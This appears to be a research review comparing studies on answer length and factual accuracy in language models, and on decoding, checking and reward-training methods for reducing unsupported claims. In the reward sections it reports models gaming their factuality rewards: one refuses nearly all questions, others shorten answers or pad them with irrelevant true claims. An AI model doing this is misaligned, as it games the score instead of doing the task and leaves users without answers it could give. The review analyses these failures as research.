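Verbose answers were less accurate than concise ones, scoring 12.07 points lower on average, even though Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, which if anything favours long answers. The largest gap was for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers, where concise answers scored 55.79 and verbose ones 28.19. In a few cases verbose answers did better, by as much as 9.43 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions about books and scripts.

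The models were also less certain when they wrote longer answers. For open models, the team measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens it writes. For a closed model, they measured how much repeated answers to the same question differed.

First-token probabilities suggest how this happens. When asked for the average sentence length in a dataset, Llama 3 8B gave a probability of 48% to "Average" and 18% to "15", the start of the correct answer, 15.5. It wrote "Average sentence length: 16.5 words". When asked for the number of people in a satisfaction study, it gave 98% to "34" and answered correctly with "34,432 users". If the model is uncertain about the number, a vague opening word is less likely to be wrong, but the model then has to give a number anyway to complete the phrase.

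### Why this correlation doesn't show that length causes errors

A hard question can make a model's answer both wordy and wrong. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues sorted answers by length afterwards instead of assigning lengths, so the concise and verbose groups contain different questions. If the verbose group has more hard questions, it will score lower even if the extra words do no harm. Models also imitate the length of their tuning data, which may explain some of the wordiness.

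The team's results contain some evidence for the influence of difficulty, because different models tended to be verbose on the same questions. The team tested three pairs of models, each with a weaker and a stronger member, on the five sets. If verbosity in the two models were unrelated, the share of questions on which both were verbose would be about the product of their separate rates. It was higher than that in 13 of the 15 comparisons. On the 30-document questions, Gemma 2 9B was verbose 27.07% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 11.95%, so by chance both would be verbose on about 3.2% of questions. They were both verbose on 8.29%.

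When the team kept only the first four tokens of Llama 3 8B's verbose answers about research papers, recall fell from 44.93% to 43.13%, so most of the correct answers had already appeared by then. This test couldn't have detected harm from the extra words, because removing words can never raise recall.

Length can still be a useful warning sign. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do. But the correlation can reverse when different models are compared. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers were more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. That probably reflects differences in ability between the models, because GPT-5.5 came second with about 990 words per answer, while the wordiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote about 2,320.

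Zhang and colleagues put the warning sign to use in a cascade. A weak model answers first, and if its answer is verbose, a stronger model answers instead. These are the average shares of verbose answers across the five sets:

| Cascade | Stronger model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, then GPT-4o | 29.39% | 16.16% |
| Llama 3 8B, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.47% | 10.82% |
| Gemma 2 9B, then Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.24% | 11.61% |

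The cascade beats the stronger model alone because its final answer is verbose only if both models' answers were. A version that also controlled cost scored higher on word overlap than choosing between the two models at random at the same cost. The cascade only needs length to indicate which questions are hard for the weak model, so it works whether or not length causes errors. It also changes the model along with the length, so its success doesn't show whether length causes errors.

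### Longer answers from the same passages

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* comes closer to a causal test of faithfulness. In an experiment described in an appendix, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen had GPT-5.1 answer 50 questions three times each from the same retrieved passages. The three prompts asked for one short sentence, an answer based on the context, and a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 also judged the RAGAS faithfulness of each answer.

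| Instruction | Average tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Based on the context | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Across all 150 answers, each additional 100 tokens was associated with a 0.126 drop in faithfulness, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 0.06 to 0.19. Nearly all of this drop comes from the detailed answers. The shortest answers scored slightly below the middle group, and length was almost unrelated to faithfulness within either group.

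The team then corrected for length. They fitted a line relating faithfulness to the logarithm of the number of tokens, *n*, and used its slope, β, to adjust every score to the average length:

corrected score = score − β × (log n − average of log n)

The correction reversed the order, putting the detailed answers first. According to the paper, short answers had an advantage only because they contain fewer claims that could fail.

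The lower score can't be explained by longer answers having more chances to fail, because RAGAS measures the share of claims that are supported. If each claim has an 80% chance of being supported, the expected score is 0.8 whether the answer has one claim or ten. Adding claims would lower the expected score only if one unsupported claim made the whole answer fail. The score fell because claims in the detailed answers were supported less often, or because the judge was stricter with long answers.

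The instruction largely determined the length, so correcting for length also removes most of the instruction's effect, which the experiment set out to measure. The corrected figure for detailed answers is an estimate of how they would score at a length that probably few of them had.

The calculation used for the biographies also gives a rough estimate of support for the added text here. If the number of claims again grows in proportion to tokens, the passages supported only about 57% of the extra claims in the detailed answers, compared with 86% of the claims in the middle group. That is far below the roughly 89% for GPT-4o's longer biographies, but the two figures measure different things, because a true claim that the model adds from parametric knowledge can pass BAFE's check and fail the RAGAS one.

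The wording of the request also affected more than length, since asking for supporting facts encourages the model to add some of its own. Elsewhere in the same paper, the prompt asked the model to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the passages were insufficient. These answers were longer than the one-sentence answers, but their faithfulness was 0.16 to 0.18 higher. The paper attributes the higher scores to wordy answers having more claims, yet it gives the same reason for the lower scores in the length test. A simpler explanation is that the instruction to cite passages kept the additions close to the source.

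### Disagreement between judges

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Levy and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rescore 80 answers, and 66% of its scores were within 0.1 of GPT-5.1's. Claude Opus 4.7 rescored another 220, and only 50.9% of its scores were within 0.1. Its scores differed from GPT-5.1's by 0.245 on average, about the same as the gap between the detailed answers and the middle group. Many of these differences cancelled out in the overall averages, which were 0.697 for Opus and 0.727 for GPT-5.1.

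Two human experts agreed well with each other on 50 answers (correlation 0.96) and fairly well with GPT-5.1 (0.83 and 0.77). This supports using GPT-5.1 as a judge to compare averages, but it doesn't rule out a bias against long answers, because only GPT-5.1 scored the length test.

Judges can differ much more than this. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) compares judges on questions from MuSiQue, one of the sets in the length test. GPT-4.1 judged 88% of the answers faithful, while GPT-5.4 judged only 47% of the same answers faithful. The two agreed about as often as they would by chance.

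## Trials of methods for reducing unsupported and false content

A model that declined every question would never state a falsehood, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show that a remedy works. A useful trial measures how much of an answer the source doesn't support, how much is false, how much correct detail the answer keeps, and how often the model declines questions it could have answered. Few trials report all of these. RESET, routing and shortened training answers require new training on chosen data, the cascade needs a second model, and instructions to abstain lose some correct answers. Other methods change how a trained model selects words, check its output, or train it with a reward for accuracy.

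### Favouring what the source makes more likely

Context-aware decoding, which *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced, leaves the model's parameters alone and changes how it picks each token. At every step the model predicts the next token twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. Tokens that become more likely with the source then get extra weight. If *c* is the source, *x* the question and *y*_<t the answer so far, the adjusted probability of the next token *y*_t is:

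p(y_t) = softmax[(1 + α) logit(y_t | c, x, y_<t) − α logit(y_t | x, y_<t)]

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives 0.9 as the suggested value for sources that contradict the model's knowledge, and notes that predicting twice doubles the computation.

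Suppose a passage names London as the capital of France. With the passage, the model gives "London" a probability of about 40% and "Paris" about 60%. Without it, the figures are 1% and 99%. If α is 1, each token's weight is its squared probability with the passage divided by its probability without the passage. That gives London 0.16/0.01 = 16 and Paris 0.36/0.99 = 0.36, so London's share rises from 40% to 98%.

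Dividing by a tiny probability can also give nonsensical tokens a high weight. A token with a probability of 0.1% with the passage and 0.0001% without it would get a weight of 1, more than Paris. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such decoders therefore need a plausibility limit, which restricts the choice to tokens that already have a reasonable probability under the model.

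The formula does less to reduce unsupported additions. If a model is equally likely to mention Mullingar with or without the passage about One Direction, the formula leaves that token's score unchanged. The addition becomes less likely only if the source makes some other token more likely at that point. The method also assumes that the source is reliable. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) points out that the model's own knowledge is sometimes more reliable, and that when this knowledge already agrees with the source, too strong an adjustment can disrupt the text.

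In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested context-aware decoding on four sets of questions, each question paired with a passage. Most of the passages contradict what the models learned in training, and the answer counted as correct is the one in the passage. The table shows the published accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four sets. The prompting method changes only the wording of the prompt.

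| Model | Passage only | Prompting method | Context-aware decoding | FaithfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.0 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 78.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.2 | 62.8 | 61.6 | 80.7 |

Context-aware decoding improved accuracy in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set and reduced it in five. On average it did no better than the prompting method, which needs only one prediction per token.

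The errors suggest that the gains are small because pushing a model towards the passage doesn't help it find the right part of the passage. The team counted how often a model kept its own answer despite the passage, and how often it picked the wrong answer from the passage. On the MuSiQue dataset, a decoding method of this kind cut the first error from 13.6% to 7.3% but raised the second from 5.2% to 14.3%. The combined error rate rose on both MuSiQue and a second dataset, SQuAD.

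FaithfulRAG, the team's own method, has the model write down the information it already has about the question and break this into separate facts. Software then finds the parts of the passage that most resemble those facts, where the two are likely to conflict. The model drafts an answer from these parts, checks whether the draft is reliable and complete, adds more of the passage if necessary, and answers again. This raised accuracy in all 12 combinations, by 14 points on average.

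Those gains are in faithfulness. When the passage is wrong, as in FaithEval's counterfactual questions, a higher score means the model gave more false answers based on it. The scores also don't measure how much unsupported material the model included with an expected answer.

### Checking a draft

Another approach removes unsupported content after the model has finished its answer. *Only Say What You Know* describes a version that uses outside evidence. A reasoning model writes out its thinking and then its answer. VeriScore splits each step of the thinking into claims and searches the web for support. A step is labeled "unreliable" if too few of its claims have support. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new.

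Rewriting 1,000 drafts to remove claims that VeriScore had rejected raised their average factuality score from 67.79% to 79.80%. In a check with GPT-5, 96% of the rewritten answers were fully supported by the original thinking and answer, so the rewriting added little new content. However, VeriScore was used both to select the claims for removal and to score the results, so removing a true claim that it had wrongly rejected would also have raised the score.

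Results are much worse when the model has to check itself. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested chain-of-verification on base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In this method, a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them and revises the draft. On LongFact, the number of supported claims, measured as recall against a target of 64, fell by between 29% and 38%. Precision rose or fell by less than three points, and a judge preferred the checked answers to the originals less than 20% of the time.

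Tuned models might revise their drafts better than these base models did. But a model that gets a fact wrong will often get it wrong again when it checks that fact, and using a search to check avoids this problem.

### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Training can reduce errors without extra work at answer time. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a reward from an automatic fact-checker.

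Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, is a poor reward because a model can raise its score by writing less or by replacing specific claims with general ones that are hard to get wrong. An answer whose only claim is correct has a precision of 1, while an answer with 47 correct claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.94. Preference pairs have the same bias toward shorter answers, because removing false statements tends to make the more accurate answer the shorter one.

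Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, also found that a model can drift off the subject. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and continued with many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three parts. If VeriScore extracts *T* claims and finds support for *F* of them, the reward is:

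R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

The first part is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, but because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less than the one before. In the third, *w* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned it on its own most precise answers and then applied the reward. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answer was better than the original model's.

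| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

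The model in the third row is the best on precision and detail alone, but its answers did worst with the judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that these answers were full of correct statements with little relevance to the question. Their main model, in the fourth row, has no separate reward for detail.

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here. The 1 added to the formula's denominator probably helped, because an answer with a single, correct claim scores only 0.5, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 0.88. Training on preference pairs with DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model (67.8%), but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. No human checked any of these results.

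### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a simpler reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A language model compares the whole answer with web pages that the team collected in advance. The reward is 0 if this model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Claims that the pages don't address do not lower the reward, and neither does answering "I don't know".

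Every claim is another chance to lose the whole reward, so dropping a claim helps whenever the claim is doubtful, but not when it is certain. A separate penalty, not the reward, encourages detail. This penalty grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. When the team set it too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

With a suitable penalty, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote biographies with an average of 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims it dropped were therefore ones the checker could not support. The average share of unsupported claims across two long-answer tests fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

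The model also learned to abstain. The published figures make it possible to work out the cost on two sets of short questions, where the prompt told the model to admit uncertainty:

| Answers per 100 questions | PopQA, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 and 18 | 49 and 44 |
| Wrong | 71 and 27 | 50 and 28 |
| Declined | 8 and 55 | 1 and 28 |

After training, the model gave about two fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones on PopQA. The trade-off was worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it gave about five fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the training had not removed the model's knowledge of the facts.

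The average score on ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, rose slightly from 61.6 to 62.2. A reward based on VeriScore lowered it to 59.6, mainly because a judge rated the model's open-ended answers lower. That comparison is a little unfair to VeriScore, since the reward left out the relevance component that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary.

### A checklist of facts the model knows

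Li and colleagues try to preserve detail by rewarding the model for including facts that it is known to be able to state. Their method is called KLCF. For each training question, a base model writes eight answers, software splits them into claims, and a checker compares the claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, form a checklist. During training, each item on the checklist is consistent with the new answer, contradicts it or is missing from it:

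recall reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

precision reward = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

A small model adds a truthfulness score for all claims in the answer, including those not on the checklist. It learned this scoring from claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted, so training needs no searches. A length penalty discourages padding, and smaller rewards cover general quality and format.

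Changing the weights shows the effect of each part. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the base model. Recall and precision were measured on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and a judge compared answers on LongFact.

| Factual rewards | Recall | Precision | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
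| Checklist and truthfulness equally | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

In the last row, rewarding precision raised it by 29 points, but the model gave far fewer correct facts and the judge usually preferred the untrained version. Combining the rewards maintained recall and still raised precision by 12 points.

KLCF also improved Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary tuned model. On LongFact, its recall rose from 0.412 to 0.686 and its precision from 0.788 to 0.808. With a target of 64 claims, this means roughly 26 supported claims per answer before training and 44 after. The figures also imply that unsupported claims rose from about 7 to 10 per answer, even though a larger share of the claims was supported.

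### Training with and without a source

Most factuality rewards apply to closed-book questions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, included questions about supplied documents as well. For long answers their reward is:

reward = a − 0.2b − 0.2d

Here *a* is 1 if the reference text supports every claim and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty *b* applies to garbled or repetitive text. The penalty *d* is meant to keep answers from becoming too brief. It is 1 for a sufficient answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some detail, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one.

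This penalty is small compared with the loss from a mistake. A bare answer that is certainly correct earns 0.8. A rich answer earns 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise, so it is the better choice only if the chance that every claim is supported exceeds 80%. Adding ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being supported, would lower that chance to 60%.

The models' answers became shorter after training. The table gives the average number of claims per answer before and after, calculated from the published totals and accuracy. FACTS Grounding supplies a document, and the other two tests are closed-book.

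| Test | Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | MiMo-7B | 12.1 to 5.1 | 2.1 to 0.3 |
| FACTS Grounding | Qwen3-4B | 7.1 to 3.9 | 1.4 to 0.3 |
| Biographies | MiMo-7B | 3.8 to 3.1 | 15.9 to 8.2 |
| Biographies | Qwen3-4B | 4.8 to 6.1 | 11.8 to 1.9 |
| LongFact | MiMo-7B | 19.7 to 14.5 | 3.6 to 1.4 |
| LongFact | Qwen3-4B | 20.3 to 14.3 | 2.3 to 0.4 |

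When the models were given a document, training removed about four-fifths of the unsupported claims, but also between 45% and 58% of the supported ones. Some of the supported claims it removed may have been padding. The share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35.0% to 79.4% for MiMo and from 47.1% to 79.4% for Qwen, partly because shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be unsupported.

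Refusals may account for most of the 44.2% of Qwen's responses to biography requests that passed. Qwen declined about 30% of the requests after training, and the scoring counts an answer with no claims as correct.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore detail. Rewarding answers that a judge considered more informative than the original model's hardly changed the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly produced longer answers and the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

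Effects on mathematics depended on the model. MiMo's score on a 2024 competition rose from 49.2 to 65.0, while Qwen's stayed at 62.5 and its score on the 2025 competition fell from 50.0 to 47.5. Abstention depended on the prompt. In a separate run, only half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when necessary. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, the model did not abstain on any of the unanswerable questions.

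### Tying the answer to what the model knows

A reward for the whole answer doesn't identify which of the model's claims are doubtful. *Only Say What You Know* mainly proposes calibration-aware generation, which trains the model to mark doubtful claims. The training examples are the checked and rewritten drafts described above, with the "reliable" and "unreliable" labels left in the thinking. After training, the model writes the labels itself and bases its answer on the steps it has marked as reliable. It can therefore explore freely in its thinking but claim less in its answer, without a search or a second model. Smaller models get additional training from a larger one that already works this way.

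Average F1@K over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 65.6 to 70.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. The Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while their thinking became at most 13% shorter. F1@K does not count supported claims above the target, so the answers may have lost some correct detail without affecting the score.

When the researchers randomly changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the model's answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. This shows that the model uses the labels, and it is better evidence than a correlation would be that uncertainty about specific steps controls how much the model writes.

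The same study tested other approaches on its benchmarks. Training models to abstain reduced Llama's average from 61.5 to 24.2, because a model that declines to write a long answer also withholds everything it knows. Binary RAR and a VeriScore reward each added more than six points for Llama but almost nothing for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the two models on which Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large reductions in error. However, the two studies used different measures, and a model that drops many false claims and a few true ones can improve its precision without gaining much on F1@K.

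Supplying evidence helped far more than any of this training. On biographies, Qwen3-8B scored 39.9 without a source and 84.4 with retrieved passages. Calibration-aware training raised these scores to 49.6 and 88.2.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses an estimate of the model's knowledge, but for short questions. The model answers each training question six times. The method labels it as having the knowledge if at least one answer is right, and as honest if all six mean the same thing. These labels give four possible states, which the method writes into the prompt in words. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times is labelled "no knowledge but honest", so the "honest" label describes consistency more than honesty.

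The reward is a value between −2 and 2 that depends on the state, plus 1 if the answer is correct. As the formula is written, that value is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't by itself make the model prefer one answer to another. In a final step, the system retrieves three Wikipedia passages and a separately trained model corrects the answer. With Llama-3-8B, the complete system correctly answered 74.26% of the questions it was thought to know. Most of the improvement seems to come from the final step, because the system gained about 10 points over ordinary tuning with retrieval but only 1.2 points without it.

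### An independent test of five methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods and compared them on one model. Three were FLAME, FAITH and FactGRPO, their name for the three-part reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The other two were FactAlign, which trains on labels for whole answers and single sentences, and KnowRL, which rewards correct answers and refusals to short questions. They did not test Binary RAR, KLCF, the reward used by Wang and colleagues or calibration-aware generation.

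The first step was to repeat each method's own experiment. None reproduced in full.

| Method | Result | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography precision over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Answers preferred to those from standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy, before and after | 1.92% and 4.56% | 2.00% and 5.71% |
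| FactGRPO | Gain in biography precision | 21.2 points | 1.1 points |
| FAITH, without retrieval | Gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

FLAME's gain in accuracy partly held up, but its claim to preserve helpfulness did not. The FactAlign model its developers released did beat its base model, by 2.7 points. The retrained version left out a set of general preference data, which suggests that the gain depends on that data.

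KnowRL's result was reproduced, but it means very little. Its accuracy figure leaves out refusals, and the released model refused 93% of the 500 questions, compared with 10% before training. Accuracy rose from 9 right out of about 450 answers to 2 out of 35. The reward favours refusing whenever an answer's probability of being right, *p*, is below two-thirds. It gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so the expected reward for answering is 3*p* − 1. In four of the team's own runs, the model ended up refusing nearly everything, though a gentler set-up avoided this.

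To compare the methods directly, Amatya and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one. They used VeriScore to score long answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 general requests for facts, and GPT-4o to grade answers to 1,000 SimpleQA and 817 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives some of the results.

| Training | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | TruthfulQA, right | TruthfulQA, declined |
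|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 42.4% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 43.5% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 40.3% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 23.1% | 36.8% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 17.0% | 2.9% |

No method produced a substantial improvement. FAITH had the highest precision because its answers had shrunk from 274 words to about three. The short answers in its tuning data probably caused this, since the shortening appeared before any reinforcement learning. FactGRPO had the highest F1@K on biographies, but its lead of 1.7 points was statistically significant only after the team excluded irrelevant claims, and it was no longer significant at a slightly different value of K. FactGRPO also declined to answer many more TruthfulQA questions and lost 18 points of accuracy.

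This is partly because the rewards give credit for the wrong things. The FactGRPO reward gives a true claim full credit whether or not it answers the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model wrote that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward. That version was trained without the relevance part, but adding it made no measurable difference, probably because it can contribute at most 0.1.

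For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained supported but irrelevant claims. The untrained model also produced such claims. Excluding them lowered its precision on biographies from 35.1% to 28.3%, about the same drop as for the trained versions. The training therefore didn't create the padding, but a reward that counts padding as success doesn't discourage it. These figures may overstate the problem, because two human annotators agreed with only 55% of the automatic judgements that a claim was irrelevant.

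The negative result is less conclusive for FactGRPO than for the other methods. Its run had 11% of the published number of training steps, and the original had trained all of the model's parameters. In the study of calibration-aware generation, a VeriScore reward produced a gain of more than six points on Llama-3.1-8B, which also suggests that such rewards can work with enough training. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once and on one model, so their study doesn't show how much results would vary across runs or models.

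They also found that the choice of measure mattered more than the choice of method. When they checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method with long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Human annotators who checked 300 claims agreed with 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A model trained to score well on VeriScore would therefore learn to avoid some true statements as well as false ones.
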